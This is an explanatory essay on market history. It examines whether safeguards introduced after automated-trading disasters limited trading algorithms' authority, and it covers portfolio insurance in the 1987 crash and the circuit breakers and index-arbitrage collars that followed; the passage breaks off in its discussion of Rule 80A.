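# Whether automated trading disasters from 1987 to 2012 slowed the automation of markets

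## What does it mean to give a trading algorithm authority, and how could a disaster reduce it?

A trading algorithm is a program that makes some or all of the decisions about what to trade, when, where, at what price and in what size. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, describes professional trading without such programs as an exception. Commentators commonly blame automated trading for three market disasters: the crash of October 1987, the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and Knight Capital's loss of 1 August 2012. After each one, regulators, exchanges and trading firms added safeguards, including trading halts, automatic checks on orders and switches that shut a program off. Those safeguards may have reduced the authority that firms give their programs, left it unchanged, or made people comfortable enough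 to give them more.

### From a decision to a trade

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to sell 100,000 shares of one company. The manager sends an order to a broker, a firm that handles such instructions for clients. The manager can use a market order, which requires the broker to take the best price available at that moment, or a limit order, which sets the worst price the broker may accept.

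The broker then chooses where to send the order. *Market Centers*, a short guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists the main destinations. An exchange is a marketplace where traders buy and sell stocks. A market maker is a firm that posts prices at which anyone can buy a stock from it or sell the stock to it. If it buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.02, it earns the two-cent gap, called the spread, in return for the risk that the price moves while it holds the shares. An electronic communications network matches buy and sell orders automatically, and some brokers fill orders from shares their own firm holds. The SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013) explains that even an online investor's order goes to the broker first, and that the price can change on the way.

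People once did all of this by hand. In Marketplace's *So you want to buy (or sell) shares on the stock exchange* (2024), the finance professor James Weston describes how someone would walk a paper order across the floor of the New York Stock Exchange to the spot where that stock traded and wait for a seller. Knight Capital commissioned *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010) but left its authors editorial control. The paper describes the market that replaced that floor as run by computers "with little human interaction or real-time oversight".

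Two of the three disasters involved index futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date, and an index future is a futures contract on a stock index such as the S&P 500, which tracks large US companies. CME Group's *What is an Index Future* explains that the two sides settle in cash instead of delivering shares, mostly on quarterly dates. CME Group runs the main US market for these contracts, and its popular "E-mini" contract is worth $50 times the index, according to its *Trading the S&P 500*. With the index at 6,000, one contract represents $300,000 of stock. A fund that owns $300 million of shares can therefore offset most of its market risk by selling 1,000 contracts, which is much quicker than selling hundreds of separate stocks. When futures and stock prices diverge, traders buy in the cheaper market and sell in the other, which soon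 brings prices back together and means that a program's heavy selling of futures also affects stocks.

### Which decisions a program can take

The pension fund's sale involves several decisions that a person or a program could make: whether to sell, how much and at what price, when to send each piece, where to send it, and when to stop. European law classes the automation of some of these decisions, but not all, as algorithmic trading. The FCA's *algorithmic trading*, an entry in the UK regulator's handbook, defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically decides whether to start an order, sets its timing, price or quantity, or manages it afterwards, with limited or no human intervention. The definition excludes systems that only forward orders to a trading venue but includes programs that slice an order before sending it, as ESMA (2022) confirmed in an answer about the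 same wording in EU law.

The most ordinary job for a trading program is splitting a large order into small ones. An execution algorithm might break the fund's 100,000 shares into 500 orders of 200 shares and place them over an afternoon, so that other traders do not see a large seller and mark the price down. The manager still decides what to sell and how much. Programs have the most authority in high-frequency trading, which is very fast automated trading for a firm's own account. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a 2014 briefing for the US Congress, quotes an official working group that listed the use of algorithms for each individual transaction "without human direction" as one characteristic of such trading.

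In its 2026 briefing, ESMA treats a trade as algorithmic even if a trader must approve every order, provided that a program set any of the order's terms. This is sensible for a supervisor, who wants firms to test the program either way, but it makes the legal category a poor guide to how much power a program has. A program that can't act until a person approves has much less power than one that trades all day unattended.

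### Four dimensions of authority

An algorithm's authority is what it may do without a person's approval. The rules for human brokers show how finely such authority can be divided. *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lets a broker choose the price and time of an order for a definite amount of a named security with only the customer's oral permission. For ordinary customers, that permission expires at the end of the business day unless they sign an instruction extending it. To choose the security or the amount, the broker needs written authorization beforehand. A supervisor must then approve each such order promptly and review the account often for trading that is excessive in size or frequency.

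The same distinctions apply to programs. An algorithm's scope is the set of decisions it makes. The execution algorithm in the example has a narrow scope because it chooses only the timing and prices of a sale that somebody else ordered. A high-frequency program that also chooses what to buy has a wide scope. A person can keep some control over scope by choosing the program. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* (2019), SEC staff treat brokers as exercising their own discretion when they choose among algorithms, or between a passive and an aggressive setting.

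Size is how much money the algorithm may commit. A firm might cap each order at $100,000, but that does little to limit the total if the program can send any number of orders. ESMA therefore expects firms that split a large order into slices to limit the original order, each slice and the running total of the slices, partly to catch a program stuck in a loop.

Speed is how fast the algorithm acts without review, and it multiplies the effect of size. A program that sends fifty $100,000 orders a second commits $5 million every second. If a supervisor needs twenty seconds to notice a fault and react, the program will have committed $100 million, even though every order passed its check. Limits on the number of messages, or on how often a strategy may repeat itself, restrict speed.

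Revocability concerns who or what can stop the program, and how reliably. Several parties may hold that power. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed in 2015 to require controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange, but later withdrew the plan. ESMA wants a firm that rents its algorithm from a vendor to be able to suspend the program without the vendor's consent. An algorithm that several parties can halt immediately has less authority than one that only its own programmers know how to shut down.

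The amount a program trades and the limits on what it may trade can move in opposite directions. Suppose a firm trades $50 million of stock a day. In the first year, a program handles $15 million of that, or 30 percent, and people handle the rest. The program can send single orders of up to $2 million and trade up to $200 million in a day before an automatic check stops it. Then the firm has a scare. Two years later, the program handles $45 million a day, or 90 percent, but the firm has lowered the limit on a single order to $100,000 and the daily limit to $60 million. Automated trading has tripled, while the most a faulty program could trade in a day before the check stops it has fallen by 70 percent.

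The program's authority grew somewhat in scope, since it now handles orders that the firm used to keep for people, but shrank considerably in size. The two have no common measure, so anyone who claims that authority rose or fell has to say which dimension they mean. Conversely, a firm could hold the automated share at 30 percent and raise the daily ceiling to $1 billion, and no statistic on automated trading would show the change.

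### Three hypotheses about the safeguards

A disaster can reduce a trading algorithm's authority without any new rule. The firm that lost money may switch the algorithm off or go out of business, or clients may refuse to have their orders handled by an algorithm. A disaster can also reduce authority by leading to safeguards, and there are three plausible accounts of what those safeguards did.

The constraint hypothesis is that safeguards reduced algorithms' authority by blocking orders that firms would otherwise have sent, or by making some strategies too costly to run. The no-effect hypothesis is that firms carried on as before, perhaps because the rules required what careful firms already did, or because the limits were too high to matter. The permission hypothesis is that safeguards made automation acceptable. A board that would otherwise never let a program trade unattended might agree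 once there was a hard limit and an off switch, and a regulator might stop asking for stricter measures.

| Evidence | Constraint | No effect | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share of trading | Falls, or grows more slowly | Keeps to its earlier path | Grows faster once the safeguard exists |
| Limits on size and speed | Tighten, and block orders that firms wanted to send | Sit far above normal trading | Loosen over the years as confidence builds |
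| Strategies | Firms abandon some and do not rebuild them in another form | Continue, or end for unrelated reasons | Firms start new ones that they had held back |
| Decisions by people | Return to traders and risk managers | Stay where they were | Give way to automatic checks |

The automated share is the easiest of these to find and the least informative. If it began to fall when the safeguard was introduced, that would be strong evidence of constraint. But a rise fits all three accounts, because a safeguard can slow growth without stopping it. The share is also hard to measure consistently. The Congressional Research Service noted that high-frequency trading has no agreed legal definition, and SEC staff have warned that proxies such as high message rates capture many other kinds of computer-assisted trading. Under ESMA's treatment of human approval, the share can miss a loss of authority.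 If a firm reacted to a disaster by making a trader approve every order, its program would lose most of its authority, but all of its trades would still count as algorithmic.

Limits inside firms are better evidence, but a firm can obey a rule requiring them and still barely restrict its programs. ESMA distinguishes a hard block, which stops an order over a set limit and which a trader may not override, from a soft block, which only warns. EU rules make hard blocks compulsory but let each firm set the limits according to its own appetite for risk. When national supervisors examined these controls in 2024, they found that most firms had them, though practice varied and was "not always robust".

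Abandoned strategies and decisions handed back to people are the closest evidence that algorithms lost authority. But a firm may drop a strategy because a safeguard made it unworkable or because it lost money, and the safeguard is responsible only in the first case. The same selling rule may also return later under a new name.

The clearest evidence that safeguards led people to permit more automation would be a firm, client or regulator that agreed to it and gave the safeguards as its reason. Angel and colleagues hinted at this attitude in February 2010, before the flash crash. They supported an SEC proposal to require risk controls at brokers that let clients trade directly in the broker's name, but also warned that badly designed rules could handicap the electronic firms that had replaced most traditional dealers. They saw checks on orders as compatible with leaving automation alone. Their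 paper does not show that anyone gave a program more freedom because of such checks.

More than one of the three accounts could be true. A rule could limit the size of what programs may do and, for that reason, persuade firms to give the programs a wider scope. The answer may also differ from one disaster to the next.

### The problem of the counterfactual

Suppose programs did 20 percent of trading in the year of a disaster and 50 percent ten years later. If their share would have reached 70 percent without the safeguards, the safeguards slowed automation a great deal. If it would have reached 50 percent anyway, the safeguards had no effect on it, and if it would have reached only 35 percent, they sped automation up. The recorded figures are the same in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the counterfactual, the path the market would have taken without the safeguards,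 which nobody can observe.

Guessing that path is difficult because so many other forces were also promoting automation. Angel and colleagues credit the growth of electronic trading to cheaper computing and communications and to regulatory changes that had nothing to do with preventing crashes. New rules on the handling of orders came in 1997, and in 2001 US markets began to quote prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar. A 2005 regulation freed electronic platforms to compete with the New York Stock Exchange, whose share of trading in its own listed stocks dropped from 80 percent in January 2003 to 25.8 percent in December 2009. These changes would make it hard to detect any slowing caused by the safeguards of 1987. The two later disasters came less than 27 months apart, so a change in, say, 2014 could stem from either.

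Comparisons can narrow the uncertainty when a safeguard bound some firms, markets or strategies and spared others, because the spared group suggests what would have happened without it. Market-wide halts are the hardest to judge this way, since they apply to everyone and leave no spared group in the same market. Timing also helps, and a sudden change on the day a rule took effect is more persuasive than a gradual one over several years. Some of the effect may have left no trace in trading data. If a risk committee turned down a strategy in 2013 because of what happened to Knight Capital, the strategy never traded, and only the committee's own papers would show that it had been proposed.

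## What did portfolio insurance do in October 1987, and what became of it?

Portfolio insurance was a rule for selling stocks, or futures on a stock index, as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. It was meant to keep a fund from ending the year below a chosen value. On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell almost 23 percent, and funds that used portfolio insurance were among the heaviest sellers. Investigators still disagree about how much of the fall those funds caused. Pension funds have mostly avoided the strategy since then, which makes it a natural candidate for a program that lost authority after a disaster.

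### Making a put option out of stock and cash

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price on a set date. If a fund owns a stock index worth $100 and a one-year put at $100, it can sell the index for $100 at the end of the year however far the market has fallen, and it keeps any gain if the market rises. But the put costs money, and in the early 1980s many stocks had no options market.

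Rubinstein and Leland (1981), in *Replicating Options with Positions in Stock and Cash*, explained how an institution could make its own option. When a stock rises or falls by a dollar, the price of an option on it moves by some fraction of a dollar. An investor who holds that fraction of a share, along with the right amount of cash or borrowing, gains and loses almost exactly what the option's owner does. The fraction changes as the stock price changes, so the investor has to keep adjusting the holding.

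For a fund that wants a floor under one unit of an index, the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 gives the number of units to hold. Leaving dividends aside, it is:

Holding = N(d1), where d1 = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

Here S is the index level, K the floor, r the interest rate, T the number of years left and σ the volatility, a measure of how widely the index's yearly returns vary. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts d1 into a number between 0 and 1.

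If an index is at 100, with a floor of 100, one year to run, volatility of 20 percent and an interest rate of zero, d1 is 0.02 divided by 0.20, or 0.10. N(0.10) is about 0.54, so the fund holds 0.54 units of the index and keeps the rest in cash. If the index drops to 90 the next day, d1 falls to −0.43 and the target holding to 0.33 units, so the fund has to sell about 0.2 units after prices have already fallen.

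| Index level | Units held | Value of stock | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.72 | $79.0 | $35.3 | $114.3 |
| 100 | 0.54 | $54.0 | $54.0 | $108.0 |
| 90 | 0.33 | $30.1 | $73.5 | $103.6 |
| 80 | 0.15 | $12.4 | $88.8 | $101.2 |

The fund starts with $108 rather than $100 because the protection costs about $8, which the fund pays gradually through trading losses. If the index falls to 90 and climbs back to 100, the fund sells 0.2 units at 90, buys them back at 100 and loses $2. Rubinstein and Leland say that, in principle, such losses add up to the price of the option by the final date.

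The plan depends on being able to trade as the index falls. If the index drops straight from 100 to 90, the fund still owns 0.54 units and has $102.6, a dollar less than the $103.6 it needs to keep the plan going. A drop straight from 100 to 80 leaves it with $97.2, already below the floor.

Most vendors of the strategy traded index futures, and several had no access to their clients' shares. The strategy sold well. *This Is the End* (Bookstaber, 2017) notes that investors had large gains to protect after five years of rising prices. The promise of a quick exit also made some of them bolder, and pension funds that adopted the strategy typically put more of their money into stocks. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) quotes a Wall Street Journal article of 12 October in which people worried that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

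### 14 to 20 October

The most detailed account of the following week comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed and Nicholas Brady chaired. Its staff reconstructed events from records of individual trades. They estimated that portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of stock by mid-October, having grown more than fourfold during 1987.

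On Wednesday 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and members of a House committee proposed ending tax breaks for corporate takeovers. Stocks fell, and as they did, portfolio insurers sold index futures. Index arbitrageurs, who trade on gaps between futures and stock prices, bought those futures and sold stocks, which spread the selling to the New York Stock Exchange. The insurers sold futures worth about $530 million on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday, when the Dow lost 108 points, its largest one-day point drop up to then.

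By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10 percent in three days. Under a typical model, a fall of that size required selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio. On the lowest estimate of insured assets, $60 billion, that meant at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other traders understood how much the insurers had to sell and could see them falling behind, so they had a strong incentive to sell first and buy back later at lower prices.

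Monday began with so many sell orders that many specialists, the dealers assigned by the exchange to keep trading orderly in each stock, did not open their stocks during the first hour. The published index therefore still used Friday's prices for those stocks, which made futures look extremely cheap by comparison. Arbitrageurs sold stocks because of that gap and got much less for them than they had expected. They then rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, which set off a rally at about eleven o'clock.

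Portfolio insurers overwhelmed the rally by selling about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of stocks between 11:40 and 2:00, while the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. One institution began the day selling futures, then started selling stocks as well. By early afternoon it had sold thirteen baskets of shares worth almost $100 million each.

After two o'clock the exchange's automated order system, DOT, was running so late that arbitrageurs began to withdraw. Their purchases had been holding up the futures price, which now fell far below the stock index and scared off potential stock buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed at 1,738, down 508. Over the day, insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, more than 40 percent of the volume excluding floor traders' trades for themselves. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of stocks.

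Tuesday's trading came close to an experiment on how the insurers' selling affected prices. Prices opened sharply higher, the insurers resumed selling, and S&P 500 futures fell 27 percent between 10:00 and 12:15. The New York exchange had barred brokers from sending index arbitrage orders for their own account through DOT, so few arbitrageurs were buying futures. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading, which cut most of the insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened just after one o'clock, the insurers sold again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

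The suspension also took a frightening futures price off traders' screens and left anyone who wanted exposure to the market with no cheaper substitute for stocks. Companies' announcements that they would buy back their own shares contributed a good deal to the afternoon's recovery. The recovery therefore isn't proof that the insurers were driving prices. The Dow closed up 102 points.

### How much did the computers decide?

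Portfolio insurance was less automatic than its reputation suggests. Insurers ran their models periodically and traded in batches because, as Carlson explains, updating the models took time and every trade cost money. The models produced a ratio of stock to cash, which people turned into orders. Brokers on the trading floor in Chicago carried out the futures orders. DOT sent orders for baskets of stocks electronically to the specialists' posts in New York, where they came out on printers that at times could not keep up.

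People also overrode the models. Staff of the CFTC, the futures regulator, interviewed managers of some of the pension funds most active in the market that week for its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988). One manager sold futures on 19 October until the firm reached the largest position the exchange would allow it. One of the firm's clients, a large pension fund, then ended its program and told the manager to aim to hedge 50 percent of the fund's stocks instead. Another fund stopped selling at about noon because futures had become so cheap, although its program still called for sales. A third decided to sell no futures that day, whatever its model indicated, but did sell some stocks.

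The largest vendor also sold less than its program required on the 19th. Leland, one of its founders, describes this in *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, his 2011 Foresight review for the UK government. During the day, the firm's trader said that placing every order the program required would send the futures market "to zero", and was advised to hold back. Leland estimates that portfolio insurers wanted to sell almost three times what they did sell that day.

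The Task Force went further and called Monday's sales a "small fraction" of what the formulas dictated. That may be fair for Monday, when insurers still had a backlog from the previous week, but it is too strong for the whole episode. The Task Force estimated that the formulas required $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over those days. From its tables, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, count $13.75 billion of actual sales over the four trading days from 15 to 20 October. Insurers therefore made between just under half and just over two-thirds of the required sales.

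The models had little authority when measured by scope, size, speed and revocability. They calculated how much to sell, but their users could ignore them, and a client could cancel the arrangement in the middle of a trading day. The trades would probably still count as algorithmic under ESMA's present guidance, since a program had set their size. The models were influential because clients had agreed in advance to follow them and, until that Monday, mostly did. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday.

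If Leland's estimate is roughly right, full automation would have made things worse, because a program connected directly to the market would have tried to sell nearly three times as much into the same shortage of buyers. Human judgment kept some orders from the market, but so did the exchange's position limits, the delays in DOT and Tuesday's suspension of futures trading.

### The case against the Brady report

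The Task Force concluded that bad news started the decline and that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds then made it much worse. Traders who sold in anticipation of that selling also contributed, it found. Its recommendations included circuit breakers covering stocks and futures together.

The insurers' selling looks larger or smaller depending on what it is compared with. Their futures sales on 19 October were over 40 percent of volume as measured by the Task Force, which left out floor traders. The CFTC put sales by institutional hedgers, a slightly different group, at 20 percent of all trading in S&P 500 futures. The insurers' futures and stock sales together came to about $6 billion, which Leland estimates was 15 percent of the day's combined trading in stocks and futures. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*,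 put their share at perhaps 12 percent of net selling and doubted that this was enough to matter. The $6 billion was less than 0.2 percent of the value of all US stocks.

The CFTC's staff focused on what people had begun to call the cascade theory. In this theory, insurers sell futures, which pushes the futures price below the value of the stocks. Arbitrageurs then buy the cheap futures and sell stocks, stock prices fall, and the insurers' models require more selling. The staff checked trading records for each half hour and found that the timing did not fit the theory. Insurers sold futures all day on the 19th, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls in futures prices. Index arbitrage shrank after two o'clock, just before the worst of the collapse.

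They also showed that much of the morning's gap between futures and stocks was not real. They built a substitute index using only stocks that were trading, and at ten o'clock the gap between it and the futures price was close to zero, compared with 10 to 12 points in the published figures. So stocks and futures had fallen together at the opening, rather than futures pulling stocks down.

Finally, a purely mechanical fall should reverse once the selling stops, and this one didn't. A week later the Dow was only 55 points above its close on the 19th. By then it had also dropped 157 points in one day, when the surveyed firms reported no index arbitrage. The staff attributed the fall to "a massive change in investors' perceptions".

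These are good arguments against a strict loop running through index arbitrage, but they are much weaker evidence that portfolio insurance was not to blame. Traders who expected the insurers to sell could push prices down before the insurers placed an order, so the price falls need not coincide with the insurers' sales. The CFTC stressed in its summary that surveyed firms sold nearly 52 million shares on the 19th through computer-assisted programs unrelated to arbitrage, compared with the 37.5 million that arbitrageurs sold. But almost 40 million of those 52 million shares were portfolio insurance. Some insurers had stopped relying on arbitrage and sold directly in the stock market, so the cascade could happen without it.

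Leland also has an explanation for the missing rebound. In 1990 he and Gérard Gennotte built a model in which investors treat a falling price as a sign that somebody knows something bad. If they cannot tell that a seller is merely following a formula, they hold back from buying, and modest selling can push prices down a long way and keep them there. The effect nearly disappears if they know why the seller is selling. Leland's example is the Japanese government's sale of $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT a year after the crash. The sale was four times what portfolio insurers had sold on the 19th, and all in a single stock, but the price barely moved because everyone knew who was selling and why.

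In 1988 Leland and Rubinstein used the 0.2 percent figure to ask how so little selling could bring down so large a market. By 2011 Leland had changed his position and thought this selling could have produced the whole 20 percent fall without any substantial change in what companies were worth.

Kyle and Obizhaeva answer the same question with numbers. Albert Kyle had served on the Task Force's staff. They compare sales with a normal day's trading, and think economists are wrong to compare them with the total value of stocks. They also adjust for bets arriving far more often in the market as a whole than in a single stock. They estimate that one day in index futures corresponds to about 225 days in an individual stock, so selling 5 percent of a day's volume in the futures is like selling 5 percent of a stock's volume every day for 225 days.

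In their formula, the predicted fall grows with the fraction of a day's volume sold, the cube root of total dollar volume, and volatility raised to the power 4/3. The insurers' $13.75 billion of sales came to 67 percent of a normal day's combined volume in stocks and futures, which gives a predicted fall of about 17 percent, compared with 0.63 percent under the conventional method. The Dow fell 32 percent from Wednesday morning to Tuesday's low.

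The 17 percent estimate deserves some caution, because Kyle and Obizhaeva calibrated the formula on orders in individual stocks between 2001 and 2005 and applied it to entire markets in earlier decades. It predicts a fall of 46 percent for the crash of 1929, but the actual fall was 25 percent. Even if the 17 percent is right, about half of the 1987 decline had other causes.

### The falls abroad

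Another objection is that the crash was international. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20 percent that month. The US decline was the fifth smallest in local currency. Asian markets other than Japan's began to plunge before New York opened on the 19th, and countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller losses. A follow-up article, *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies*, calls the similarity across countries uncanny and treats it as a reason to doubt any explanation confined to one country.

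If portfolio insurance was essentially an American product, the other countries are the closest thing available to a control group, though an imperfect one. The Asian plunge on Monday followed three days of heavy selling in New York, where prices, according to the Task Force, tended to lead those elsewhere. A shock that began in the United States could therefore have spread through investors who watched the Dow. That would explain why other markets fell, but it explains less well why most of them fell further than the US market, or why they mostly kept falling through the end of October after the US market had steadied. Computer-directed trading is also a broader category than portfolio insurance, so its link with smaller losses is weak evidence about portfolio insurance itself.

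Roll's comparison shows that a market could lose a fifth of its value with few portfolio insurers of its own, but not that such insurers were harmless in the American market, where several were trying to sell at once.

The economist Robert Shiller argues in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988) that the strategy was largely a formal version of an old habit, selling when losses reach a certain point. In his survey just after the crash, 5.5 percent of institutional investors reported using portfolio insurance, but 10.2 percent had some policy of selling at a certain loss, as did 10.1 percent of wealthy individuals. Fund managers also told the CFTC that they would have sold stocks if they had not had futures to sell. Shiller thinks that many investors were already expecting a crash. About half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days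 before the 1987 crash.

The role of portfolio insurance in the crash is still disputed. The SEC concluded in 1988 that trading strategies involving futures were not the sole cause but had made the declines faster and worse. Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, call portfolio insurance the only plausible explanation for the size and sequence of events, but that is hard to reconcile with the falls abroad. The SEC's view fits the evidence better. Something was pushing stocks down across the world, and in the United States portfolio insurers added a large volume of selling that others could anticipate, with little regard for price. The numbers support attributing at most about half of the American decline to portfolio insurance.

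### Why clients left

The first clients dropped portfolio insurance before anyone had written a new rule. The pension fund that ended its program on 19 October did so because its manager could not sell enough futures to provide the protection the fund had paid for.

Within months, Rubinstein identified the programs' weakness, which was that they all assumed trading would be cheap and prices would move without large jumps. Both assumptions failed in the crash. Most programs kept their clients above the promised minimum, but many did worse than those clients had expected. Cautious programs that had hedged about half the portfolio before the crash probably did better than aggressive ones that had to sell during it. Futures had normally traded within about a tenth of a percent of stock prices, but at the worst point they traded 10 percent below. Leland calculates that selling them had become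 more than a hundred times as expensive.

Portfolio insurance was also blamed for the crash. Two weeks afterward, John O'Brien of Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, the leading vendor, told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the firm had never really had a public image before and that its image now "begins as a tarnished one". Leland later joked in the South China Morning Post's *Still a believer* about having gone from hero to goat.

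Rubinstein correctly expected fewer funds to trade this way afterwards. Leland wrote in 2011 that pension funds, mutual funds and other direct owners of stocks had typically avoided such strategies since 1987. So an algorithm did permanently lose authority with the clients who had mattered most. But the evidence suggests this happened because customers were disappointed that the floor they had bought under the value of their portfolios depended on finding buyers in a panic, not because of safeguards.

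### The same rule in other hands

Investors still wanted protection, and Rubinstein predicted that more of them would get it by buying actual options. A put keeps its promised price even if the market jumps, so its owner doesn't have to sell as the market falls. Leland describes how this developed into what he calls "closet" portfolio insurance. Savers buy a fund or an annuity with a guarantee, and the provider typically covers the guarantee by buying a put from an investment bank.

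The bank then has the problem the pension fund used to have. Because it has sold a put, it loses money when the market falls, so it protects itself by selling stock or futures in advance. In the earlier example, a bank that had sold the put would need to be short 0.46 units of the index at 100 and 0.67 units at 90. As the index fell, it would have to sell about 0.2 units, the same amount the pension fund's own program would have sold.

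Other rules produce similar trades for different reasons. Many banks and funds limit the amount they could plausibly lose in a day or a month, and must cut their holdings when losses shrink their capital. Volatility-targeting funds hold less stock when prices swing more widely. A fund that simply keeps its expected swings constant halves its stock holding when volatility doubles. Volatility usually jumps when prices drop, so these funds also tend to sell in a falling market, although they don't promise investors a floor.

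Banks have some advantages over the insurers of 1987. They can offset options they have sold with options they have bought and hedge only the difference. But Leland points out that banks sell more options than they buy, so they still have some hedging to do, and outsiders can find it difficult or impossible to learn how much. By his own theory this is a serious drawback, because unexpected selling moves prices most.

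## Did the rules written after 1987 hold computer trading back?

The rules written after the 1987 crash slowed index arbitrage on volatile days, but computer trading as a whole kept growing. Other reforms made markets more automated, because some dealers had stopped trading during the crash and order systems had lacked capacity.

### The ban of 20 October 1987

The New York Stock Exchange imposed the first restriction on the morning after the crash, when it barred brokers from using DOT, its order system, to do index arbitrage for their own accounts. Arbitrageurs have to trade a large basket of stocks at the same moment as the futures, which is very hard to do by hand.

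Phelan (1988), the exchange's chairman, told a Senate committee that the reason was a shortage of capacity. The exchange and its members had planned for a peak of at most 450 million shares a day, but 604 million were traded on the Monday. Index arbitrage used about 15 percent of the system's capacity, and the exchange wanted to free that capacity for other investors.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms thought the ban had contributed greatly to Tuesday's collapse in futures, because it kept away arbitrageurs who would normally have bought them. Futures fell as much as 40 index points below stocks. At their lowest, they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the Dow itself stayed above 1,700. The Task Force compared the gap to a billboard warning investors of further declines.

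Phelan disagreed. He said that volume and volatility had fallen as the exchange applied its restrictions. On Wednesday the exchange extended them by asking members to stop index arbitrage for their own accounts altogether. It had also surveyed 302 institutions and found that 55 percent had not known about the limits. Of those that had known, 95 percent bought at least as much stock as they otherwise would have.

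The survey doesn't refute the Task Force's argument, because the futures price could have frightened institutions that knew nothing of the ban. But the ban can't fully explain that price, because false rumors that the futures clearinghouse might fail were also scaring off buyers that morning, and nobody can separate the two effects.

The official studies of the crash reached conflicting conclusions. Roberta Karmel, a law professor and former SEC commissioner, compared them in an article that Grundfest (1988) circulated with a bibliography in *October 19*. Some treated stocks and futures as one market that needed better links, and others called for the two to be unlinked or changed. The exchanges did some of each. They agreed to halt stock and futures trading together, and New York also adopted "collars" that restricted index arbitrage, the main link between the two markets.

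### Halts for the whole market

A working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC proposed the halts in May 1988. Gould (1988), a Treasury under secretary, told Congress that they would replace unplanned closures with planned ones without making closures more frequent. He called narrow limits that often shut the market "self-defeating". The New York exchange's version, Rule 80B, took effect in October 1988 and measured falls in the Dow from the previous day's close.

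| In force from | Smaller fall | Larger fall |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12 percent): one hour | 400 points (19 percent): two hours |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5 percent): 30 minutes | 400 points (7 percent): one hour |
| Early 1997 | 350 points: 30 minutes | 550 points: one hour |
| April 1998 | 10 percent: up to one hour | 20 percent: up to two hours, or the rest of the day |

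The percentages shrank because the Dow kept rising while the point limits stayed the same. By 1996 a fairly ordinary bad day could have closed the market, and regulators pressed the exchanges to raise the limits. The exchanges did so in 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October 1997, fears about Asia's economies pushed the Dow down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, by 2:36 in the afternoon, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points within 24 minutes, which set off the 550-point halt at 3:30 and ended the day's trading half an hour early.

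The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff study, examined whether the limits had pulled prices toward them. Traders who fear being locked in may sell before a halt, which makes the halt more likely. This is called a magnet effect. The staff measured how fast the stocks in the S&P 500 fell during each part of the day:

| Period on 27 October 1997 | Average fall per minute |
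|---|---|
| 9:30 to 1:03 | 0.01 percent |
| 1:03 to 2:35 | 0.03 percent |
| 3:06 to 3:30 | 0.10 percent |

The staff called the evidence for a magnet effect at the 350-point limit mixed. The Dow had come within seven points of the limit at 1:59 and then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume did not jump just before the halt. The evidence was stronger at the 550-point limit. Almost every firm the staff interviewed said the limit had made a second halt virtually inevitable, and the gap between buying and selling prices was 47 percent wider than on a comparison day the week before. But fear was growing anyway, and the staff did not think they could settle the question from a single afternoon.

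If there was a magnet effect, it probably came from people rather than programs. Firms that traded on quantitative models told the SEC that they had followed those models fairly closely all afternoon. The models did not account for a halt, and the firms could not have changed them in time. But some human traders stopped buying as the limits approached, and a few firms saw institutions hurry to sell.

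The staff described the half-hour halt as "benign but of little utility". No firm needed the time to find cash, and most waited. Every trader interviewed thought the early close was a mistake. The next day the Dow fell another 2.6 percent and then rallied to close up 4.7 percent.

Regulators responded by making halts much less likely. From April 1998 the limits were percentages, which the exchange converted into points every quarter, and a 10 percent fall after 2:30 no longer stopped trading. A 30 percent fall would close the market for the day. Prices did not reach any of these limits before the end of 2009, even in the financial crisis of 2008. Market-wide halts therefore kept trading programs out of the stock market for a total of one hour in more than twenty years.

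### A collar on one strategy

The collars in Rule 80A applied to index arbitrage and were triggered far more often. In January 1988 the exchange began an experiment that closed DOT to index arbitrage once the Dow had moved 75 points from the previous close. It lowered the limit to 50 points in February. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Say NYSE ‘Medicine’ Just Made the Patient Worse* pointed out that arbitrageurs could still send their orders by hand. The rule therefore slowed the strategy without forbidding it.

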